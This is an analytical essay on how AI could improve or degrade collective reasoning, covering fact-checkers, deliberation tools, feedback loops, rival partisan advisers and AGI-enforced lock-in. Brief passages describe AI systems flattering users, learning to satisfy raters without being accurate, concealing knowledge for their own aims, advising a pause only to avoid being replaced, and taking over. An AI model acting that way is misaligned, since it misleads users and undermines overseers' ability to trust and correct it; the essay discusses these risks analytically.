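Checking a claim about the present can be much quicker than waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. But a fact-checker that catches most false claims can still be unreliable, because it may also flag many true ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false. An AI checker that recognises 90% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones will flag 90 of each, so half the claims it flags are true.

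People also have to interpret an AI fact-checker's verdicts correctly. In an experiment DeVerna and colleagues reported in 2024, people judged political headlines with help from ChatGPT. The model recognised about 90% of the false headlines, but it didn't make people better on average at telling true from false. They believed true headlines less when it wrongly called them false, and believed false ones more when it was unsure. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy wouldn't by itself stop people from taking "unsure" as mild support.

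An AI tool could trace claims to their sources without having to decide whether the claims are true. For example, a legislator might read in ten articles that most AI systems show signs of distress. The tool could follow the links and find that nine of the articles rely on one press release, while the tenth cites a survey of users, not a test of the systems. She could then open the original documents herself. People could always do this work but seldom have the time. The tool can't help if the original evidence is secret or wrong, and a language model may misread a source, so the tool should show the exact passage it relies on.

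Someone still has to decide which corrections the public sees. On the social network X, users write notes correcting misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one political camp and 20 to another. A partisan note that 90% of the larger camp and 20% of the smaller one find helpful gets 76 votes. X's method favours a fairer note that 65% of each camp find helpful, even though it gets only 65 votes.

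Since 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, while people still rate them. This could provide corrections for many more posts if enough people rate the notes. It gives developers a reason to train programs on those ratings, and a program can learn to please both camps without becoming more accurate. People who disagree about politics can share a false belief, and X's method would not detect it.

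### Helping groups deliberate

AI can also help a group work out what its members agree on. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system for this in *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about reasoned public debate. Each member first writes an opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the language model revises it.

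In tests with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, but a machine can serve thousands of groups at once. In a later trial in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on each other's ideas for its future, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. The trial had no comparison town that planned in the usual way, so it is unclear whether it led to better plans.

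The Habermas Machine did not check facts, so a group using it could agree on a statement that is false. A group divided over digital minds might also accept the statement that AI systems deserve "appropriate protection" without resolving its disagreement. And a mediator that looks for common ground can leave out a correct objection if only one member raises it. The tool is therefore better suited to finding a compromise between people who want different things than to determining whether a machine can suffer.

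In his Forethought essay on practical steps, MacAskill argues that groups could also vote in much better ways. Under the most common system, a voter names one candidate and says nothing about the rest. Researchers have long preferred alternatives such as approval voting, in which people support as many candidates as they like, but major institutions have hardly adopted them. AI could explain the issues to voters and record their preferences in far more detail. New institutions could also use simulations to compare voting methods before choosing one. The obstacle is that a new method shifts power, so those who benefit from the old one resist it, and better software doesn't remove that resistance.

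### Whether AI will lag behind in philosophy and strategy

Finnveden would like AI to be relatively better at understanding the world, through work such as forecasting and philosophy, than at building new technology. The reverse may happen by default, because developers can most easily train AI for what they can measure. It is easier to measure whether a company has built a powerful technology than whether it correctly predicted that releasing it would cause a disaster.

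Readers objected to the hopeful view of AI in Forethought's spring 2026 article, saying that AI might create difficult questions about values and risks much faster than it helps to answer them. The computer engineer Wei Dai, known for his work on cryptography, has made the same objection for several years. He argues that this could happen because current AI learns from huge amounts of data or from feedback that is quick and easy to get, which mathematics and coding can provide but philosophy and long-range strategy can't. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast and philosophy twice as fast, two years would bring twenty years' worth of technological progress but only four years' worth of philosophical progress.

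Dai also thinks AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms. A system may get better at producing plausible arguments without getting better at finding correct ones, and its flattery can convince people that their bad ideas are good.

The success of AI forecasters counts somewhat against this objection. Finnveden says that understanding in general requires messy evidence from many fields. Political forecasting does too, and AI systems have improved at it very quickly. But forecasters also get a clear score within months. The systems' weakness on conditional questions fits Dai's account, because no one can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Progress in mathematics is even weaker evidence about philosophy, since mathematicians can check a proof.

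Direct evidence about philosophy is scarce. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* considers whether heavy training on checkable tasks might weaken open-ended thinking. If so, an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) would be better at philosophy than the final model. Researchers could test this by asking experts to compare essays by both versions without knowing which version wrote each one. But the experts might prefer the more fluent essay, so even this test would rely on the human judgement that Dai worries AI could mislead.

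The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that people generally can't verify philosophical answers, but sees reasons to think AI could still do good philosophy. People have managed to do some philosophy without verified answers, because they can notice contradictions, draw out consequences nobody had seen, and test a principle against cases it was not designed for. An AI system could do much of this faster, and a claimed contradiction between two stated principles is fairly easy to check.

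Dai has noted that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because scientists have to wait for experiments while philosophers and strategists mostly have to think. But he remains worried because the number of arguments grows so quickly. If every argument gets five replies, the tenth round alone contains almost ten million. Someone has to judge which are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. People might then let AI choose the conclusion as well as the arguments, or choose the wrong one themselves.

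The objection is therefore strong as a warning about how developers train AI now, but weaker as a prediction that philosophy must lag. Finnveden suggests research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. For example, an AI adviser could break an argument into small steps, and a person could check a random sample. This would make well-supported claims easier to believe than poorly supported ones. It works less well when every step is sound but the argument leaves out something important.

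### What becomes scarce when AI builds the tools

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI systems do most of the work of designing and building these tools. Forethought thinks developers could make several useful ones with existing models but have not yet put in the effort. If AI supplies that effort, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The scarce resources will then include computing power, people's trust, and "ground truth", meaning a way to check whether a tool's answers are correct.

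A forecasting system can earn trust through the accuracy of its past forecasts. A service that labels news as true or false is more dangerous, because once millions rely on it, its labels can promote the service and discredit its rivals. Building such a service currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. If computing power alone becomes enough to build one, a propagandist could do it as easily as a responsible organisation.

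AI tools for philosophy have the least ground truth to check answers against. Suppose a company trains an AI adviser to clarify difficult concepts and rewards it whenever users find its answer helpful. Users can't easily tell whether an answer clarifies a question or merely satisfies them, so the adviser may learn to give answers that are only satisfying. A legislature could then pass a law on digital minds based on a persuasive but confused argument. Using a second AI system to judge the first helps only if errors shrink from one system to the next. If the judge has a similar blind spot, more computing power will make the adviser better at exploiting it.

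A user needs to see many results to tell a good forecasting tool from a bad one. Suppose one tool is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and another on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. After 20 questions each, the worse tool has about a 29% chance of having done at least as well. After 200 questions, the chance is about 1%. An independent group needs to set the questions in advance, so that a company can't choose which 200 to publish.

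Where no score exists, users need to be able to inspect how a tool works. Forethought recommends open systems with an audit trail, a record that outsiders can examine when people dispute a tool's honesty. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives, which often lack the money to build the best tools, could afford to test other people's. Since AI will not speed up everything, these organisations could start collecting human judgements now. For example, they could record how experienced researchers discuss a hard question and later use the records to train or test AI systems.

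### Trusting AI too little or too much

MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to fail by relying too little on AI advice than too much. People may distrust AI, and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Privacy concerns and purchasing rules make adoption especially hard for governments, and officials may have no time to learn how good an AI adviser is. If AI develops very fast, even an ordinary delay could leave a government making its most important decisions without the best advice available.

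In one experiment described earlier, people usually rejected correct AI advice that contradicted their first judgement, but in another, wrong advice made them far more confident. Whether it is worse to trust an AI adviser too little or too much depends on how often the adviser is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose an official and an AI adviser disagree on a series of yes-or-no questions, and the adviser is right on 80% of them. An official who always follows the adviser will be right 80% of the time, and one who follows it on a random third of the questions will be right 40% of the time. If the adviser is right on only 40% of the questions, the official would do better to ignore it and be right 60% of the time.

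MacAskill's guess is therefore most plausible for questions on which advisers can show that they are right, such as short-term forecasts. On moral questions, nobody can calculate what percentage of an adviser's answers are right, and a fluent adviser may win people's trust before anyone knows whether the trust is deserved. Forethought worries about this in conceptual research. A government could easily trust AI too little and too much at the same time, by ignoring an accurate forecast that its procurement rules make hard to buy while its ministers privately rely on a chatbot for answers to moral questions.

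Finnveden gives some reasons to expect adoption to improve. Forecasting with explicit probabilities never became common among human experts, partly because professions change slowly and the method alone didn't let outsiders outperform those experts. AI developers already measure their systems with numbers, and once the systems clearly outperform experts, clients will have strong reasons to switch to them. He also thinks people will accept a method more readily before they know its conclusions. For example, a legislature could agree on how to test an AI adviser before asking it about a disputed bill, while each party still expects the answer to favour its own side.

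Unequal adoption of AI tools also has dangers. If only the government has an excellent AI adviser, the opposition can't check the government's claims. Finnveden would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time.

### Rules for what AI systems tell people

MacAskill proposes an independent agency that rates AI models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. It would penalise statements that are true but misleading, which a simple count of errors would miss. Finnveden suggests several measurements such an evaluator could publish:

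- how many of a model's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false
- whether it contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences
- whether it becomes evasive, or changes its tone or its sources, when a question touches its maker's interests
- whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related matters with it.

The last of these is particularly useful because it doesn't require anyone to identify a misleading sentence. If people who discuss AI regulation with a company's assistant then do worse on a factual quiz about it than people who read an encyclopedia, something is wrong, even if everything the assistant said was true. But the quiz needs agreed answers, so it can't test advice about values.

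Companies can also publish a model specification, a document that sets out how they want a model to behave. If a company writes that its model will present both sides of a political dispute, outsiders can test whether the model does. A published specification doesn't guarantee that training succeeded or that the company has no unpublished instructions, so it is most useful together with independent tests.

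Some rules might need to be laws. Finnveden would consider a ban on paying developers to make their AI favour the payer. Such payments could turn millions of private conversations into advertising that users don't recognise. He would also consider banning AI systems from regularly making directly contradictory claims to different audiences. Dai has a related concern about philosophical advice, and wonders how xAI's chatbot Grok answers Elon Musk, who controls the company. A system that told each powerful person that their moral views were correct would do great harm, and no single user would see the contradiction. A ban on contradictory claims would need exceptions, because a fair adviser may explain the same law differently to a child and a judge, or argue either side when a student asks.

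A general rule against falsehood is more dangerous. Finnveden thinks a law against blatant falsehoods could be good if courts judged it reasonably and set a high threshold, but very bad if it became a way to promote a political agenda. For example, a government that wanted to avoid regulating AI could declare it false that AI systems might suffer. It could suppress that claim without winning many cases. If answering a question earns a company 1 cent and a fine costs it $1, the company will avoid any statement with more than about a 1% chance of a fine. This would exclude many true but unpopular opinions, and users might never know what the system had withheld.

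A published rating is safer than a ban because other evaluators can disagree with it. Finnveden wants institutions with different political loyalties to check the same systems, so that most people can find at least one they trust. If evaluators who disagree about politics all find that a model misleads people, the finding is hard to dismiss as partisan. He also proposes a truly non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform decisions or review whether other departments' systems are truth-seeking. A president who appointed the agency's leaders could undermine it, which is a reason not to make it the only evaluator.

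### When AI systems make the decisions

AI systems may eventually make many important decisions themselves, such as how to divide a budget or train their own successors. How well they reason would then matter more than how well the people around them reason. Finnveden points out that people might also have less reason to keep their beliefs accurate, because AI would make the decisions that affect people's power.

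A capable AI system does not automatically reveal what it has learned. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop excellent ideas about the world but give its developers only a list of prices. If people can't extract and check such knowledge, a system could use it for its own aims while people see only what they know how to ask for.

People may also struggle to recognise reasoning better than their own. An episode of Forethought's podcast considers whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and whether rejecting answers that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. If someone in ancient Rome had trained an AI and penalised strange moral conclusions, they would probably have penalised the conclusion that slavery was wrong. But a trainer who accepted every strange conclusion would have no protection against an AI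 that reasoned badly.

Good reasoning by AI could nevertheless make the transition safer. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai suggests that AI systems with enough strategic ability might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI, is too dangerous because they are not yet good enough at philosophy or at aligning their successors. They might then help people bring about a pause. This offers another way to a good outcome for people who trust AI systems of roughly human ability but fear what those systems will build.

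Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the systems are not aligned, since better strategy would also help them pursue their own goals. A system's advice to pause could also be uninformative. An honest system might advise a pause in 80% of cases where continuing was dangerous and 10% of cases where it was safe, so its advice would be strong evidence of danger. A system that was only trying to avoid being replaced by a successor would advise a pause in nearly every case, so its advice would be almost no evidence of danger.

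A model's silence could be equally uninformative. A company that loses money during a pause has a reason to train its models not to raise the subject, and it may do so without meaning to deceive anyone, for instance by discouraging answers that alarm customers. Outside evaluators could check for this by asking versions of the model from before and after that training the same question about self-improvement. Even a sincere and well-founded warning would still have to persuade the people who could order a pause, and Dai notes that they may not think to ask an AI system about its own development or trust its answer.

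## Whether good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves

The argument's fourth premise is that early differences in the quality of collective reasoning can reinforce themselves. For example, a government that relies on a poor AI adviser may ask that same adviser whether it needs a better one. If the premise is right, a small improvement made before the most important decisions could grow into a large one.

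### Why reasoning might reinforce itself

Forethought's spring 2026 article argues that people with good information and good tools can more easily recognise what would improve their reasoning further. Suppose two ministries each choose between an accurate AI adviser and a merely persuasive one. The first has a record of the advisers' past forecasts, so it can see which was right more often. The second has no such record and picks the adviser its minister enjoys talking to. The first ministry will then have better advice than the second when they next choose a tool.

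In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden observes that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough, but those who reason badly may not see which methods lead to it. Timing could also matter, because people accept a method more readily before they know the conclusions it leads to. A legislature might keep a sound method for decades after adopting it early, but might never agree on it after waiting.

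A reader commenting on Forethought's article adds that people also have to want to know the truth. When it becomes hard to tell what is true, trying to find out is less rewarding, and people fall back on loyalty to their group. Fewer people then check claims, which makes the truth even harder to find.

AI adds two feedback loops. Text that AI systems write can become training data for their successors, so one system's inaccuracies may carry over to the next. Early systems also influence what users expect, and so what companies can sell. A flawed AI adviser that arrives first may keep its users because they already trust it.

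Historically, two things have kept such loops from continuing indefinitely. The first is the need for human effort. A propagandist needs writers and willing accomplices, and the more he distorts, the more opposition he provokes. Improving reasoning also takes effort, and people tend to neglect it when things are going well. AI could do much of the work in both cases. The second is adaptation. Liars become subtler as their audience becomes harder to fool, and people who have lost trust in their sources invent new ways to check them. But AI may change what people read and hear much faster than people and institutions can adapt.

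Forethought suspects that decline could run further than improvement, though it has not explored this in depth. For example, employees might each drift into an AI-filtered view of the world, leaving their employer with a distorted picture that nobody chose, long before any regulator reacted. Both improvement and decline have limits, since some events are unpredictable however well people reason, and people are not infinitely suggestible. The outcome depends on whether the feedback loops are stronger than the forces that slow them, which the article does not measure.

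### A toy model

A simple formula makes this dependence exact. It is an illustration, not a finding, and nobody has estimated its numbers for a real society. Let q be the quality of a society's reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. In each period it changes by

change in q = r·q(1 − q)(q − ½) − s(q − ½)

Here r is the strength of reinforcement, which pushes a society away from the middle, and s is the strength of correction, which pulls it back. Taking out the common factor gives

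change in q = (q − ½) × [r·q(1 − q) − s]

The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = ½, where it equals ¼. If s exceeds r/4, the bracket is always negative, so any lead or deficit shrinks and the society returns to ½. If s is less than r/4, small departures from ½ grow until q(1 − q) = s/r. The outcome then depends on the starting point, as in the model of knowledge collapse, and the society settles at a high level if it starts above ½ and at a low level if it starts below.

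With s = 0.16, the critical value of r is 0.64. The table shows two societies, one that starts slightly above the middle and one that starts slightly below it.

| Reinforcement | Start | After 10 periods | After 20 | After 30 | Eventually |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| r = 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.536 | 0.5 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.455 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 0.5 |
| r = 1 | 0.55 | 0.612 | 0.711 | 0.779 | 0.8 |
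| r = 1 | 0.45 | 0.388 | 0.289 | 0.221 | 0.2 |

Weaker brakes can have the same kind of effect as stronger loops. If r stays at 0.6 and s falls from 0.16 to 0.14, the middle becomes unstable and the societies settle at about 0.37 and 0.63. Just past the threshold, the two outcomes are still fairly close together, so "much better or much worse" outcomes require reinforcement well above the threshold.

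The table also shows that correction can be slow even when it outweighs reinforcement. With r = 0.6, most of the original difference remains after 30 periods. An early improvement could therefore matter for a decision in the near future even if it would eventually fade.

To find out which case holds, researchers would have to measure whether small leads grow, perhaps by repeatedly testing the accuracy of many communities' forecasts. In the example, a lead of 0.05 becomes about 0.054 after one period if r = 1 and about 0.049 if r = 0.6, a difference that would be easy to miss. Researchers could also mistake luck for correction, because a community that scored well by chance will probably score lower next time. A result from 2026 may not hold in 2030 if AI keeps strengthening the loops or weakening the brakes.

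The formula assumes that correction pulls good reasoning down as strongly as it pulls bad reasoning up, which may not be true of real societies. If Forethought is right that reasoning can decline further than it can improve, the low resting point would be further from the middle than the high one.

### AI systems that learn from AI output

A well-known failure of the first AI-specific loop is model collapse, in which quality declines when developers train models on text that other models wrote. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites work on it by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). Quality declines partly because rare material drops out. Suppose one text in a hundred mentions an unusual explanation for a disease, and a new model learns from 100 texts drawn at random. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, if the next model learns only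 from this one's output, the explanation is permanently lost.

Developers can avoid this loss by keeping the original human texts and adding to them. They can also discard output that fails an automatic check. The loop is more worrying where no such check exists, and for changing facts about people. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, points out that AI systems learn from the human past, while democracy often depends on preferences people have not yet expressed. If a newspaper reported an AI system's estimate of what the public thinks instead of a poll, the next system might learn the estimate as a fact, and a real change in public opinion could go unnoticed.

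Repetition can mislead a model even without new training. A chatbot may read one observation in a report, in two summaries of the report and in a user's question, and count it as four pieces of evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to use information about where each report came from. After eight relays of the same evidence, these models' confidence had drifted 89% to 91% less than that of models with ordinary training on the task. The test was controlled and had two possible answers, and the researchers supplied the history of each report. Most text on the web has no such history, so the method would work best alongside tools that trace claims to their sources.

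### AI systems and users that influence each other

Qiu and colleagues are more concerned with a feedback loop in people's beliefs. In their formal model, many users estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy observations and tells the same AI system what she believes. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which she treats as independent evidence although it already includes her own opinion. She becomes more confident and tells the system, which passes her added confidence on to everyone else.

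The outcome depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI system gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the system's. Everyone eventually learns the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and nobody does if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users and weights of 0.1, it is exactly 1. The product is roughly the factor by which old evidence gains weight on each trip around the loop. If it is 1.1, an observation that has gone round 50 times counts about 117 times as much as a new one. The first few observations then settle the matter, and later evidence can't change it.

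The result is less alarming than "lock-in to a false belief" makes it sound. The group will not reach the exact truth, but it could get stuck very close to it if the early observations happened to be good. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each opinion less in a larger group, so the product may not be large even for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. They add that the model leaves out fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people, either of which would help correct false beliefs.

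They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On all four subjects, the agents converged near one extreme. On one of them, the average opinion moved from near the middle of the scale to about 0.9. But the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, gave them no new evidence, and ran the authority on the same model as the agents. Unlike these agents, people also argue with one another and sometimes stop listening to an authority.

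Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The pattern was clearer for model updates, with the trend in diversity turning downwards after each of the three they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of the analysis, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

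Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and something else may have changed on the same dates. The data also cover only what people wrote to a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. A user who starts asking GPT-4 mainly for help with spreadsheets hasn't necessarily become less thoughtful about religion.

Mixed groups of people and AI systems may resist the loop better than groups of AI systems alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which stories lost their variety as AI systems revised one another's drafts, while mixed groups kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed networks end up less polarised, but mentions a 2025 finding by Glickman and Sharot that working with AI can amplify small biases in people's judgement.

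Personalisation might also help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates writers whose AI assistants learn from their texts. The more each assistant learned from its own user, the more varied the writing stayed, and with full personalisation almost all the original variety remained. But people can differ from one another and still each be wrong. Qiu and colleagues argue that a personalised system only shrinks the echo chamber from a whole society to a single user.

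### Rival AI advisers

Each political camp could have its own AI adviser, a middle case between one shared adviser and a separate one for every person. Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, imagines this in a thought experiment set in 2028, which he labels speculative fiction. Supporters of Donald Trump's movement use one adviser, the far left uses another, and people in the middle use a third that shares the biases of a fairly ordinary citizen. A few academics and hedge funds use the most accurate adviser, which is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. A rival adviser has become very good at making its own users distrust the most accurate one.

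In the story, people let their advisers bet against each other, and the accurate one wins at first, but its advantage then shrinks. All the advisers come to agree on precise facts about the near future, where mistakes are damaging. The losers also develop worldviews that are hard to test or in which the bets don't matter. Their users are well informed about next month's prices and badly informed about larger questions. Because committed users are so hard to win over, the advisers compete for people who haven't chosen a side, until most people with money or power have permanently settled on an adviser.

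The thought experiment shows a weakness in using forecasting records to decide which advisers to trust. An adviser could have an excellent record on elections and still defend a false view about whether machines suffer, since no bet on that question is ever settled. The likelihood of the rest of the story depends on how much of an advantage honest systems have in persuading people, which Gooen leaves open.

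Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues come closest to testing the mechanism in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026). They say a split reinforces itself only if people with different politics choose different AI systems, the systems learn from their own users and move apart, and people then notice the differences and choose accordingly.

Some evidence supports the first link. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. About 71% of participants returned to a model they had already preferred.

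Törnberg and colleagues tested the second link by training two copies of each of three models, one on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback that was 90% Republican. Depending on the model, the two copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of unfamiliar survey questions that divide the parties. The average difference was in the expected political direction in every run. But the researchers deliberately made the contrast strong, and with gentler training the copies of two models disagreed on fewer than 4% of the questions. In a separate test on a very small model, drawing all the feedback from the whole population cut disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

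They then combined the two links in a simulation with 5,000 users and four AI models. Each model moves towards the average opinion of its users, while a second force pulls it back to neutral. With the main settings, a model whose audience stayed the same would end up five-sixths of the way from neutral to that audience's average opinion. With a stronger pull to neutral, it would end up halfway. As in the toy model, small initial differences grow only past a boundary. Users must care enough about political fit, and models must respond strongly enough to feedback compared with the pull to neutral. The experimental results are compatible with either side of the boundary, because nobody knows how large the political differences between chatbots seem to users.

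The third link is untested. Törnberg and colleagues suggest offering people the two trained copies without labels, to see whether Democrats and Republicans choose different ones. The researchers would also need to know what feedback the companies use, but they seldom disclose it.

Other research suggests that people don't want partisan advisers. *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans rated chatbots' answers to contested political questions. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher ratings to answers that raters judged unslanted. Nearly all the models seemed to lean left, and raters in 2025 placed Grok furthest left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a similar pattern in a later audit, although by then Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong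 left-wing bias?* disputes the audit's scoring, partly because it counted some well-supported claims as left-wing, such as that tariffs tend to do harm.

So competing worldviews had not clearly formed among the main chatbots when these studies took place. But Republicans in the study saw more left-wing slant in the same answers than Democrats did. Two people who both sincerely want a neutral adviser could therefore still choose different ones.

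### Whether history supports the premise

Forethought also gives historical examples, describing the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as good reasoning that reinforced itself, and closed sects as bad reasoning that did the same. Better telescopes led to discoveries that encouraged people to build even better telescopes, and scientific journals let each researcher start from what others had found. Sects often ask members to live together and to cut off relatives who have doubts. Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy, so their criticism strengthens members' belief.

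These examples show that reinforcement can happen, but Forethought mentions them only briefly and may have chosen them because they fit. Long runs of improvement or decline would occur even without reinforcement. If 1,000 communities each got better or worse at random in ten successive generations, about one would improve every time and about one would decline every time. A historian who wrote only about those two would seem to have strong evidence of reinforcement. A list of famous sects likewise omits those that broke up and the many members who left. Astronomers in ancient Alexandria and medieval Baghdad had instruments, libraries and patrons, yet their work did not lead to the sustained acceleration later seen in Europe.

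The American press became less partisan, then more partisan again. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban daily papers that covered politics advertised their ties to a party. Over the following century, cheaper printing and professional journalism gave papers a reason to compete on facts, and from 1949 a federal rule required broadcasters to present contrasting views. The government repealed the rule in 1987, and cable television, talk radio and the internet brought partisan news back. If partisanship is a fair measure of the quality of reasoning here, neither the bad period nor the good one lasted. Changes in technology and law ended both, which suggests that outside forces can outweigh any tendency of good or bad reasoning to reinforce itself.

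Soviet genetics is a harder case, because the distortion was severe and a powerful state enforced it. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In 1948, with Stalin's support, his followers took over Soviet biology. Institutes dismissed geneticists, and Lysenko's supporters trained students and judged research, creating the kind of feedback loop Forethought describes. But Lysenko lost power in the mid-1960s, soon after the fall of Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected him, and Soviet universities began to teach genetics again.

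Recovery depended heavily on people Lysenko did not control. Biologists abroad had continued their work and discovered the structure of DNA. Soviet physicists, whom the state needed for its nuclear programme, criticised him and sheltered some geneticists in their institutes. Older biologists still remembered what they had learned before the ban. Lysenko's false theory collapsed soon after his patron fell from power, which suggests that political power, more than poor reasoning itself, had kept it in place.

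The recovery still took more than 15 years, which could be longer than the period in which governments make their main decisions about AI. A similar recovery would be harder if physicists, foreign universities and older experts all consulted the same mistaken AI adviser.

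## How decisions made during the AI transition could become permanent

Soviet biology recovered from Lysenko because his patron fell from power and people outside his control still knew genetics. The argument's fifth premise is that some decisions made during the AI transition will have lasting effects. If so, a society that makes one of those decisions badly may never get a similar chance to recover.

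### The wash-out objection

The effects of most past decisions have faded, or "washed out", and critics expect the effects of present decisions to do the same. Suppose any improvement in a society's institutions has an even chance of disappearing every 50 years. An improvement made today would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that human extinction is less of an exception to this objection than it looks. People who make the objection often exempt extinction because nobody can undo it. But if most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation in time. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Human extinction would then have only about a 25% chance of leaving the region empty. Someone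 with no view on whether human civilisation would be better than its replacements should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if it were certain to leave the region empty.

AI takeover is a harder case for the critics. AI systems that seized power would probably build their own civilisation, so critics who think a takeover would be bad in the long run are judging that one civilisation would be predictably worse than another. They then need to explain why they won't judge between, say, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. They could answer that human futures resemble each other much more than they resemble AI futures, but "No Easy Eutopia" gives reasons to think human futures also differ enormously in value.

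MacAskill has to show that the effects of decisions made during the AI transition can last. In the past, people who wanted to control the future died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that kept pursuing their goals. Inventions, plagues, rebellions and invasions also disrupted their plans. He thinks advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles within years or decades. Although history has changed course many times, it could still settle into a lasting state.

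The long-run future can become largely settled even while the world keeps changing. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, including one on which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which says that lock-in happens when uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run falls sharply. For example, if one country came to dominate the world, its victory could rule out most of the futures that were possible before, even though its government might change many times afterwards.

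### How AI could preserve and enforce a rule

*AGI and Lock-in* sets out the main technical argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's powers agreed to create it and it could defend itself.

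The institution first has to preserve its goals. Suppose it stores its constitution at several sites, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption every year, and annually replaces any copy that differs from the majority. With three sites, corruption would reach a majority about once in 3,400 years, and with eleven, about once in 2.3 billion years.

People can preserve a text for centuries, but the people who interpret it change. If each generation of judges kept 98% of what the founders meant, about 36% would remain after 50 generations. With AGI, an institution can avoid this loss by storing the interpreter along with its constitution. When a later system has learned new things and its goals may have shifted, the institution can reload the original system and ask it whether the later one still follows the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton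 to explain what they meant. Small errors don't accumulate because each check uses the original system, not the previous interpretation.

The last step is enforcement. Every military and police robot would obey the constitution and would stop anyone from building robots that did not obey it. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's systems. Verifying those goals would require much better methods of working out an AI system's goals from its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

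The scheme works only if developers can give an AI system exactly the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Comparing copies also can't reveal a flaw they all share. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he names lock-in as a weak point in his argument and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

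Such an institution would preserve its constitution, including any mistakes. Suppose the founders declare that digital minds are property because their advisers wrongly tell them that software can't suffer. The enforcer would defend that clause as faithfully as a ban on torture. If the founders learned the truth a year later, they might have to fight the enforcer to act on it. They could prevent this by including an amendment procedure, and its quality might matter more than anything else in the constitution.

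### Control of the Earth and of other stars

A global concentration of power would settle who makes later decisions. A dictator could in principle reflect on his values or give up power, but nobody could make him listen to an opposing argument. He would also not need to bargain with people who held other values. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Poor reasoning could contribute to a dictatorship long before it began, for example if a parliament misjudged a foreign threat and granted a leader emergency powers with no end date.

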